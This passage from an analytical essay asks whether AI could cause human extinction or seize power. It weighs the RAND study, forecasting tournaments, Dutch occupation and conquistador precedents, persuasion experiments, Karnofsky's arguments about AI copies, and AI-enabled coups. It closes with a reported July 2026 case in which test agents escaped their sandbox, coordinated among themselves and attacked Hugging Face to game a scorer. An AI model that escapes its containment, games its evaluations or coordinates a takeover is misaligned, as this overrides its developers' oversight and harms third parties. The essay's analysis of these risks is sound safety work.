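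The fourth condition, survival without human maintenance, does not seem equally necessary in all three scenarios. According to The Sociable, the study omits it from the minimum capabilities for the greenhouse-gas scenario, which are large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and an objective of extinction. The omission makes sense if the gases would keep heating the planet after the AI stopped working. But people would have time to respond while the planet warmed, and an AI that had shut down could not stop them. The study's general claim that all four conditions are indispensable may be right, but it is less obvious for heat than for disease.

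Existing systems fall short mainly on the second and third conditions. Axios reports that the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The same article mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so none of these limitations should be assumed permanent. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

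### Whether it could happen by accident

According to a passage of the full study quoted by The Sociable, extinction from nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering would not be plausible unless an actor intended it. The study limits this claim to those three cases, so Vermeer's statement that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident" should not be read as a general finding about AI.

Three cases cannot rule out an accidental route to extinction. The team chose them because people already consider them existential threats, and two of the three involve weapons or diseases that somebody releases. A sample chosen this way will tend to contain scenarios that require someone to cause harm deliberately. It omits, for example, Critch and Tsimerman's scenario in which a machine economy covers the farmland and people starve, although nobody wants them dead.

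Even within the three cases, the argument from intent has a gap. According to the study, nobody could produce enough of the strongest greenhouse gases unintentionally, because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. That assumes observers would object and could stop it. If they didn't understand the danger, or could no longer intervene, the work wouldn't need to be secret and so wouldn't require a plot. People have emitted enormous quantities of carbon dioxide openly, and few of them wanted to change the climate. This shows that chemical change on a planetary scale can happen without anyone intending it, though it doesn't prove that extinction could happen the same way, since Vermeer doesn't regard ordinary warming as a threat to the species.

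The claim that killing everyone requires intent is more convincing for disease. An outbreak might start by accident, but then usually no one would be deliberately spreading it to villages that have closed their roads. To kill everyone, an unplanned pandemic would have to reach those villages before they knew of it or outlast their isolation.

### Methods nobody has named

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND never explains why an advanced AI would restrict itself to three familiar technologies. It argues that RAND's researchers tried to predict the behavior of something far more intelligent than themselves. A commenter on its article replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should begin by naming a strategy RAND had overlooked. Another complained that the article lacked a concrete example.

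It is fair to ask critics of the RAND hypothesis for a scenario, because a critic who declines to describe one has not refuted the hypothesis. The Observatory does offer an alternative, arguing that an AI could first make humanity surrender and then kill people at leisure, but this would still require the AI to gain control.

However, the lack of a named method is weak evidence of safety. In 1900 the best-informed scientists in the world could not have described a nuclear weapon, but their inability to do so did not show whether one was possible. An AI that did research faster than people could shorten the time it takes for an unimagined weapon to become ready for use. Published lists of methods will also always be incomplete, because it is against the public interest to ask experts to compete at inventing ways to kill everyone.

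Even an unknown technology would have to reach people before they could react, find them afterwards, or change something they all depend on. Calling the AI superintelligent does not explain which of these it would manage, or how. A critic who expects an unnamed method to succeed without tight control should at least be able to say what kind of method it would be. Someone who expects every future method to fail needs to justify that view just as much, because the physical limits on today's warheads are weak evidence about weapons that do not exist yet.

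### How forecasters used the difficulty

The difficulty of killing everyone also influenced the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in relevant fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a good record of predicting political and economic events in the short term.

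Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that much of the debate was about whether AI had any plausible way to cause extinction. Sceptics said that the logistics would be extremely difficult and that people would defend themselves. They also argued that millions of people live in very remote places, where an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. One team mentioned the two million inhabitants of the Sahara and about 10,000 people in uncontacted tribes. Those who were more worried cited engineered diseases, attacks on supply chains and technologies not yet invented, and they noted that an AI might have to succeed only once.

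The argument that the last survivors would not be worth the effort of reaching applies only to an AI that wants something other than extinction, such as power or raw materials. An AI that met RAND's first condition, the aim of causing extinction, would not stop because reaching the last villages took a lot of resources. Remoteness would protect people from such an AI only by making them physically hard to find or kill.

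The tournament counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction, so the forecasters were judging a slightly easier task than killing everyone. The organisers also asked about catastrophes, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A comparison of the two median forecasts for 2100 gives a rough idea of how often each group expected a catastrophe to go all the way:

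| Threat and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 1 in 6 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | about 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |

The last column is approximate, because dividing one median by another does not give anyone's actual opinion, and the pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament. Even so, the superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. A natural explanation is that an AI could go after the survivors, which a bomb or a virus cannot do. If that was their reasoning, they thought the last people would be hard to reach and that AI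 was the threat most able to reach them.

The participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The forecasts also depended heavily on doubts about whether very capable AI would arrive. Among the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 had been 0.225 per cent. When they were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, the median rose to 1 per cent. There is also little evidence that skill at short-term prediction carries over to events decades away. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, notes that even survival until 2100 would hardly settle whether 3 per cent or 0.4 per cent had been the better forecast.

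The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller project in April and May 2023, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical held discussions over eight weeks. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Yet at the end the worried group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by then at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. One of the main reasons was disagreement about whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Some sceptics thought the AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do so.

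The worried group pointed out that more intelligent newcomers have often driven less intelligent animals to extinction, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Humans did not need to control those animals to wipe them out, and probably never intended to. This is evidence against the idea that extinction always requires tight control of the victims. But many large mammals bred slowly, and none could work out what was killing them or warn others. Rats may be a better comparison because they are numerous, widespread and quick to adapt. People have deliberately exterminated them on hundreds of islands but have never cleared them from a continent, although killing rats has never been humanity's main project.

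## How a few have come to rule many

An agent that already ruled humanity could find the last survivors more easily than one that was still fighting it. Local officials would know who lived in each village, and people who thought the war was over would have less reason to hide. Some writers therefore accept that extinction needs control over people but think that such control can start cheaply. Their argument has three steps:

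1. The agent defeats, frightens or wins over enough people to end organised resistance, which takes far fewer deaths than killing everyone.
2. It takes over institutions that people already obey, such as ministries, police forces and armies.
3. Once nobody can remove it, it can take as long as it likes to kill everyone.

The Existential Risk Observatory illustrates the first step, taking control, with the Dutch surrender in 1940. The 1,150 deaths it counts in Rotterdam were about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population. Defenders of the argument add that a ruler could later order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people build a weapon under a false pretext.

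### What the Dutch had lost by 14 May 1940

The figure of 1,150 comes from an official list of Rotterdam's dead. According to DutchNews.nl's *First official list of victims of Rotterdam bombing published after 82 years* (2022), the list covers five days of fighting and includes 210 Dutch and 125 German soldiers. On 14 May, the day of the heaviest raid, 711 people died. *German and Allied bombing raids on the Netherlands (in numbers)*, from NIOD, the Dutch institute for war and genocide studies, gives 650 to 900 civilian deaths for that raid. The Observatory's point still holds with these corrections, since the dead were a tiny share of the population on any count.

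The raid was only the last of several blows, however. NIOD's *The loss of Dutch lives (in numbers)* puts the army's dead at about 2,300, most of whom died in those five days. Germany also lost about 2,000 men and more than 200 aircraft, and it could bear those losses only because it had a large, obedient army.

*Military Operations in the Netherlands from 10th* (Doorman, 1944), written by a Dutch staff officer, describes the Dutch position on the morning of the surrender. German troops had broken through in the south and reached the river at Rotterdam. The Dutch had abandoned their main defensive line in the centre of the country overnight. Their air force had practically ceased to exist, and their anti-aircraft guns were running short of ammunition. The French were retreating towards Antwerp, and the Allies could send no aircraft or soldiers. Doorman still insists that the army on the ground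 had no immediate reason to give up. The exiled government's information bureau published his book during the war, so he had a motive to present the army as undefeated.

Even on his account, the threat to bomb more cities worked because the Dutch could neither stop the bombers nor hope for help. He thinks they might have defied the threat if help had been likely. German raids on Britain killed more than 40,000 people between September 1940 and May 1941, six or seven times the Dutch toll as a share of the population, but Britain fought on. It had a working air force, the sea around it and some prospect of allies. The number of people killed before a surrender is therefore a poor measure of what it takes to force one.

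The Dutch case does support the Observatory in another way. The government had left for England and put General Henri Winkelman in charge of the defence, so the decision to surrender was his alone. Germany had to convince him to order the army to stop, rather than defeat or persuade nine million people.

His order did not end all Dutch resistance. The navy's ships sailed for England, and the government continued the war from London. The province of Zeeland was not part of the surrender, and according to the Joods Monument, an online memorial to the Dutch victims of the Holocaust, troops there held out with French support for a few more days. An agent trying to take over the world would need surrenders from nearly 200 governments, and from armed groups that obey none of them. It might not need all of them at once, but any that held out could shelter refugees, attack its machines and warn the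 others.

Winkelman also surrendered to save lives. In his radio speech that evening, which Doorman reprints, he told the Dutch he wanted to prevent more innocent deaths. Many people were relieved, according to the Anne Frank House, but hundreds of Jews killed themselves in the months after the invasion because they expected something much worse. If Winkelman had believed Germany would kill the whole population anyway, he could not have expected surrender to save anyone. An agent that wanted everyone dead could gain control this way only by hiding its aim, at least until its victims had given up the means to resist.

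### A small administration and a large crime

On 29 May Germany installed a civilian administration under Arthur Seyss-Inquart, an Austrian Nazi. With a few thousand German officials at most, it supervised the Dutch state instead of replacing it. The ministers had fled, but the secretaries-general, the senior civil servants in each ministry, stayed in their posts. Under pre-war instructions, officials were to remain if their work would help the population more than an invader. Most mayors, police officers and railway staff stayed too.

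The persecution of the Jews then advanced in steps, most of which looked like ordinary paperwork. In October 1940 officials had to declare whether they had Jewish ancestry. Nearly all complied, and the occupiers dismissed those who declared that they did. Early in 1941 Jews had to register at their town halls, which gave the Germans a list of about 140,000 people they classed as full Jews. Jacob Lentz, a Dutch civil servant, designed an identity card extremely hard to forge. When the deportations began in July 1942, Dutch trains carried people to the border, and Dutch police soon joined in fetching them from their homes. Most of the killing took place far away in occupied Poland, at Auschwitz and Sobibor.

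Willy Lages, who ran the German security police in Amsterdam, said after the war that without the Dutch police his men could not have seized even a tenth of the country's Jews. He had an interest in spreading the blame, but the small number of German police makes the claim plausible. In 1943 about 50 Dutch members of the Henneicke Column also hunted Jews in hiding for a bounty, and they handed over more than 8,000.

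Resistance had much less effect on the deportations. In February 1941 workers in and around Amsterdam went on strike against the first round-ups, and the Germans crushed the strike within days. The occupiers frightened many people into passivity. NIOD estimates that they executed 2,000 to 3,000 people in the Netherlands during the war, almost all of them resistance fighters. They also found willing recruits, and NIOD estimates that 4,000 to 6,000 Dutch volunteers died in German service.

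NIOD puts the number of Jewish victims at 102,000 to 104,000, nearly three-quarters of the 140,000 on the register. About 40 per cent of the Jews in Belgium and 25 per cent of those in France died, although the same regime wanted to kill them all.

At least 25,000 Jews in the Netherlands went into hiding, and some 16,000 of them lived to see the liberation. Thousands more survived because the Germans usually postponed deporting Jews with non-Jewish spouses. Hans Calmeyer, a German lawyer in the occupation administration, saved perhaps 3,000 people by accepting doubtful claims that they were not Jewish. About 5,000 came back from the camps, and a smaller number had fled abroad.

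Seyss-Inquart's administration had partial control on a large scale. It directed the ministries and the police and could frighten most people into not interfering, but it could not make a farmer give up the family in his attic if it didn't know they were there. This control was enough to kill most of the group it targeted within about two years, but far from all of it. If the same proportion of the 8.2 billion people alive today were killed, more than two billion would survive.

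A worse ruler might leave fewer survivors than that. People in hiding relied on neighbours who were not on the lists themselves for food, ration cards and silence. Exempt spouses survived because German rules spared them, and those still hidden in 1945 survived partly because the Allied armies arrived. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would have no reason to make exemptions, and there might be no army coming from outside.

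But the killers also depended on people who were safe. Jews made up about 1.5 per cent of the Dutch population, so nearly everyone whose help or silence the Germans needed could expect to survive by going along. A ruler who wanted everyone dead could try to recreate this advantage by attacking one group at a time while reassuring the rest. After each round, fewer people would remain to be reassured, and they would have more evidence that the reassurances were false. Nobody would be left to kill the last group of helpers, so the ruler would need machines or some other method to finish.

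An easy conquest can be a poor guide to what happens next, as it was in Denmark. The Danish government surrendered within hours in April 1940, after fewer than 20 of its soldiers had died. When Germany tried to round up the country's 7,500 or so Jews in October 1943, a German diplomat leaked the plan, and Danish fishermen ferried more than 7,000 people to neutral Sweden. Denmark had surrendered with fewer losses than the Netherlands, yet nearly all Danish Jews survived the war. Having a refuge nearby helped, and so did the refusal of most Danish officials and police to take part in the roundup.

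### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Germany was already a great power when it took over its neighbours. An AI that had just escaped its developers would start with much less, so a better precedent would be a small force that conquered a large population far from home. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, offers three from the early sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He argues that a conqueror need not begin with a large share of the world's power or an overwhelming lead in technology.

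Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannon, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, above all the Tlaxcalans. In the capital, Tenochtitlan, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to govern through him. The city's people rebelled and drove the Spaniards out, but Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent or less of the army that took the city.

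Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, as a civil war was ending. He captured the victorious emperor, Atahualpa, in an ambush at a meeting and gave orders through him before killing him. He then allied with local factions and ruled through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital.

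Afonso de Albuquerque led Portugal's campaign to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. He too relied on local allies, but neither plague nor civil war explains his victories.

Kokotajlo draws the same lessons from all three. Each commander recruited local enemies of the existing ruler, who supplied most of his fighting power. Divisions among the locals let him defeat them one group at a time. The two who toppled empires also captured the emperor, whose subjects kept obeying him or hesitated to attack. Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain part of the commanders' success, and greater cunning or experience explains the rest. He applies this to AI by imagining a war between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and its advisers gradually become the real rulers,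 using the humans who obey them against those who don't.

He says he is not a historian, and historians would dispute several parts of the story. Ross Hassig and Matthew Restall both give indigenous peoples a much larger role in the conquest of Mexico than older accounts, which credited Spanish genius. On this reading, the Tlaxcalans were fighting their own war and found the Spaniards useful. Restall also doubts the story of Moctezuma's long captivity, which rests heavily on the accounts of Spaniards who had reasons to claim they had been in charge. If he is right, Cortés may have been more Moctezuma's guest than his controller in 1519, and may have gained power only later, by winning a civil war. For an AI, this would make having allies more important and seizing a single leader less important.

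The role of disease has caused the most argument. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, within months of his taking power. In the Andes, an epidemic, possibly also of smallpox, probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, and the struggle over the succession became the civil war that helped Pizarro. When readers raised this, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three long histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall view had not changed.

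Kokotajlo has a case, since smallpox also killed Cortés's allies and Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. But Afonso is a weaker precedent for taking over the world, because he wanted harbours rather than the empires behind them. Kokotajlo also overstates what Afonso had achieved by 1513. Afonso's attack on Aden failed that year, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its rivals, and he secured Hormuz only in 1515. Cortés and Pizarro, who did bring down whole empires, both benefited from epidemics that they had not planned and could not have controlled. These epidemics did much of the damage that their small forces could not.

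Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by noting that three such conquests came from one corner of Europe in one generation, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. The wider record is less favourable. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led an expedition to Florida in 1528. About 300 men marched inland, and only four members of the expedition returned. The Mapuche of southern Chile kept most of their land for centuries, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. These failures suggest that centralised states with many resentful subjects were easier to seize than scattered peoples without a capital, though they don't show that a small force cannot take over an empire.

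Central Mexico may have lost 80 to 90 per cent of its people in the century after the Spanish conquest, though estimates of the earlier population vary widely. Disease killed most of them, and forced labour and hunger added to the toll. The Spaniards wanted workers and tribute, so the collapse harmed their interests. But more than a million people survived, and well over a million still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Foreign rule, brutal exploitation and new diseases together did not cause extinction, even over a century.

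### What experiments show about AI's influence on people

An AI following Cortés's example would have to win allies by talking to them. Researchers have tested how well current AI systems persuade people, though never for a purpose like this one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of a preprint from June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again.

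The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. They moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the human groups. The advantage seems to come largely from volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it only matched debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

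In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat on an unrelated subject. Professional canvassers, recruited from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity, raised it by about 7 pence. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective.

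Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, after a typical gap of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation. They also note that their participants had volunteered for online studies, that persuader and participant were strangers, and that £1 is a small stake.

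None of this measures recruitment for violence. Donating takes a few seconds and costs little, and most people approve of it. Someone who agrees to kill has to overcome strong inhibitions, risk prison or death, and usually stay committed through days or months of preparation. An effect that largely disappears within months would be a poor basis for a conspiracy, unless the AI kept renewing it. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations, which would be closer to what a recruiter would try, sustain or strengthen the effects.

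Older research on obedience suggests roughly how much the physical presence of the person giving orders matters. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments in which volunteers were ordered to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were secretly fake. With the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 volunteers went to the maximum. When he gave orders by telephone, 9 of 40 did, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than ordered. Critics doubt that all the volunteers believed the shocks were real. But if the difference holds for AI, a system that can only send messages would have less power to make people do harm than its success with donations suggests.

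A few people may still be susceptible. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion. It encouraged him more than it recruited him, since he was mentally ill and had tried to get close to the royal family before he began using it.

An AI could partly make up for weak persuasion by approaching many people. If it asked 100 million people to commit murder and one in 100,000 agreed, it would have 1,000 recruits. But if even one in 1,000 of the others reported the approach, the police would have about 100,000 reports, which would expose the plan long before it was ready. An AI would do better to ask people for things that seemed harmless, such as moving money, renting a building or voting for a candidate. Evidence about donations is much more relevant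 to requests like these, so it supports the claim that an AI could win influence and paid help more than the claim that it could raise an army of killers.

### From surrender to extinction

The precedents make it hard to argue that an agent would have to subdue people one at a time to rule them. Conquerors have used surrendered armies, existing officials and local allies to govern populations thousands of times larger than their own forces. This makes control easier to gain but does not remove the need for it. Surrender might give an agent two of RAND's four conditions: command of dangerous physical systems and human help. It would not provide the other two, the aim of causing extinction and the ability to keep operating without human labour.

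The Observatory says that an AI in control could cause extinction "if desired", so much depends on whether it would want to. Most conquerors have wanted living subjects. The Nazi regime wanted to kill an entire people, but its ideology separated them from the supporters it meant to reward. An AI would need a different reason to kill everyone. It might fear that people would switch it off or build a rival, but this motive weakens as its control grows. An AI secure enough to take as long as it liked would have little to fear from the people it ruled. One that still feared them would have a reason to kill, but could not count on having unlimited time. An AI might also have no use for people and no interest in killing them, and whether it would then spare them is a separate question.

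How much control a ruler needs after a surrender also depends on who does the killing. If the ruler relied on people with simple weapons, it would need enormous numbers of them, as the Rwandan figures suggest, and the problem of the last helpers would remain. If a few people or machines released something lethal, most of the population would only have to stay out of the way, and the surrender would help by removing the inspectors, police and soldiers who might have stopped the release. This would require far less than tight control, but the weapon would still have to reach people on remote islands and in sealed shelters, including many who had never heard of the surrender.

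## Whether machines can replace human helpers

A plan that relies on human helpers can fail because they refuse, reveal it, or realise that they will die too. Machines might remove this weakness, but they would have to carry out the attack and then keep the AI running. This upkeep includes everything that power stations, chip factories and repair crews do now, and under RAND's fourth condition an AI would have to manage it without people. An AI could be very good at the attack but incapable of the upkeep, because an attack might last days and consist largely of work at a computer, while upkeep never ends and involves a great deal of manual labour.

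### Karnofsky's population of copies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat all of humanity, by which he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument therefore concerns takeover as much as extinction. He left aside why the systems would want to do this, and assumed that they would cooperate with one another. His argument relied on there being a large number of AI systems, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence that invented irresistible weapons.

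His arithmetic starts from the fact that creating an AI system, or training it, takes far more computing than running one copy afterwards. Let *C* be the number of calculations that training takes, *r* the number per second that one copy needs, and *t* a length of time in seconds. The same amount of computing can then run *N* copies for that time:

N = C / (r × t)

Karnofsky used a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to set *C* at 10^30 and *r* at 10^14, and supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so these figures give roughly 300 million copies running for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Together they could earn money, rent more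 hardware and work out how to run more copies on it.

Some readers objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the trained system. If it could afford only 1 per cent as much computing for running copies as it used for training, it could run about 3 million of them. Karnofsky replied that once a system had proved its worth, investors would put up at least as much money again, and that computing would keep getting cheaper. This seems right, but raising the money and installing the machines would take time, and other people would be building AI systems in the meantime.

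Karnofsky's figures for computing look uncertain in 2026, but not obviously too high. Outside analysts put the largest training runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10^26 calculations, some 2,000 times fewer than he assumed. If human-level AI came out of a run that size, his formula would give only about 160,000 copies for a year. But developers could run copies on more computing than the training run used. A leading AI chip from 2023 can do up to about 10^15 calculations per second, enough for ten copies at his assumed rate. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could therefore run up to a million copies, and the largest companies own far more chips than that.

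The assumption of human-level ability is harder to judge, because current systems are uneven. In 2026 AI agents broke into a well-defended company within days, yet the investigators found that the AI systems helping them read the records were often unreliable. Copies of a system would also share its weaknesses, so a million copies that misjudge the same kind of problem could not replace a million people who make different mistakes.

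None of these copies would have a body. Karnofsky responded by imagining an enormous group of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet alone. He thought everyone would rightly worry about them. They could pay, deceive or threaten people on Earth, and operate robots and weapons remotely. They would also look for a "headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. Human allies might rent it for them, so that it looked like an ordinary business.

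The comparison shows that such a group would not be harmless without bodies, but would depend heavily on people on Earth, at least at first. According to the International Federation of Robotics, about 4.7 million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2024, but most of these are arms fixed to a factory floor. Even if someone built a million machines that could travel and search, each would have to account for more than 8,000 people. Karnofsky expected companies and armies to build the machines because they would be useful and profitable, and to hand much of the control to AI. His argument therefore depends on people giving AI this physical power long before any attack.

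He also expected warning signs, such as scattered incidents of AI systems causing trouble, but doubted that these would make the world stop using AI. He noted that revolutions often have warning signs too, and people still start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. One reader answered that, unlike in a civil war, almost everyone would be on the same side against an AI takeover, so people would have a strong incentive to unite. But the reader admitted that humanity's record of uniting against global problems is far from perfect.

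### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Replacing human helpers with machines is also dangerous when a person gives the orders. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought start from rulers' dependence on human helpers, which La Boétie described. They argue that if AI could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a small group could seize a country using systems that obeyed only its leader.

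Besides robots that openly serve a head of state, they worry that developers might build hidden loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. Nobody would notice these loyalties until the systems acted on them. They also worry that a few people at a company or in a ministry might have sole use of the most capable AI, which would give those few better plans and cyber weapons than anyone who tried to stop them.

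Such a group would no longer have to fear the kind of refusals that helped defeat the Moscow coup of August 1991. Hardliners had detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the capital. But an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters had gathered, some tank crews went over to Yeltsin, and the coup collapsed within three days. The refusals mattered because the plotters had no one else to send, whereas Arendt's robot soldiers would have obeyed the order to attack.

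A developer decides in advance whether machines will refuse orders. The earlier calculation showed that a plan is much more likely to stay intact if all the helpers decide for the same reason. Copies of one AI model are an extreme case because they share the same training. If a force of 200,000 machines ran on one model, a would-be dictator would have to win over only whoever controlled the model, rather than 200,000 soldiers. But if the developer had trained the model to reliably refuse unlawful orders, the would-be dictator might have no army at all. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train AI not to assist with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and give several parties access to the most powerful systems.

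A successful coup of this kind would not threaten extinction directly, because a dictator normally wants subjects. But one reader of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a person who tried it would make it very easy for *misaligned* systems, which have aims their developers did not intend, to seize power. The plotter has to trust AI to do the fighting and governing, and can't easily use people to monitor it. After such a coup, machines would control the weapons, and the people who might have resisted them would be gone. An AI that then wanted everyone dead would not need to promise its soldiers safety or hide the plan from them, because they would be machines with no families to protect or lives to lose.

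### Whether AIs would act together

The economist Robin Hanson doubts Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems would coordinate against people. He argues that coups and betrayals are an old problem among humans and that societies have ways of limiting them, so anyone who expects AI to be different needs a special reason. In an online exchange with Kokotajlo in 2022, he accepted that AIs could become powerful but not that they would naturally form a coalition against humanity. Kokotajlo had compared humans facing AI to horses facing humans. Hanson answered that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

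Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect a coalition anyway. AIs might all be copies of one model, or the products of very similar training, and so want similar things. Even if their goals differed, they would probably have more in common with one another than with people. European powers fought each other repeatedly and still divided up much of Africa and Asia. As AI grew stronger, human allies would also become a burden to the AI factions that had them. He thought rival AIs might each recruit human supporters with false promises, then dispose of them once the AIs had settled their differences.

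He also argued that introducing machines gradually, as servants, would do little to protect humans. He imagined an island called Atlantis, which European explorers reach in 1500. Cliffs protect it from invasion, and its people admit Europeans only as servants, craftsmen and traders. But religious law forbids the islanders to learn European languages or understand European ideas. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1, run the economy and are the only people who know how the weapons work. Kokotajlo thinks the islanders should expect to lose their country long before then, however peacefully the Europeans arrived.

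The story depends heavily on the law against learning, which Kokotajlo included to represent his assumption that people won't be able to keep up with AI. Someone who accepts that assumption should worry about the islanders. It is less clear that the Europeans would act together. In real colonial wars, Europeans regularly armed local peoples against one another, and weaker peoples sometimes survived for generations by playing rivals off against each other. Other participants in these debates suggested that even small differences in aims might break up a coalition of powerful AIs, and that early competition among them could give people time to react.

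The disagreement is largely about how alike the AI systems would be, since similar training could make them all willing to join a takeover or all unwilling. Until recently, there was little direct evidence about what happens when many AI agents find one another without anyone planning it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Such evidence appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. Cotra is the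 researcher whose forecasts Karnofsky had used.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and found a way to leave a message where others could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

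Because of faults in the test, many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, and they wanted to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The agents were apparently not after money, secrets or power. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 21 wrote about helping their peers or the group. These numbers are rough, because an AI system did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. The whole effort was based on the agents' mistaken assumption that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They could have passed days earlier with answers they already had.

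No human directed the agents, but they organized themselves. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and those who took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents joined experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn from the outcome, and "recruiters" pressured those who hesitated. The agents also set rules about who owned a task and who could veto a step, but these often worked badly. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Others complained that someone had overwritten their work.

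Refusal did very little to slow the attack. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided that it was malicious and stayed out. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen access. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for data, worried that this might be manipulative and asked the others for their consent. Ethical objections stopped the plan to email, although the same group was breaking into a company's servers. This gives little reason to expect a machine helper's scruples to stop a plan, because the agents applied their scruples inconsistently and rarely changed what they did.

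The attack faded partly for reasons unrelated to refusal. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the 11 most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. The investigators don't know why, but suspect an outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. An organisation with no human commander could therefore still depend on a few leading agents and on computers that humans could switch off.

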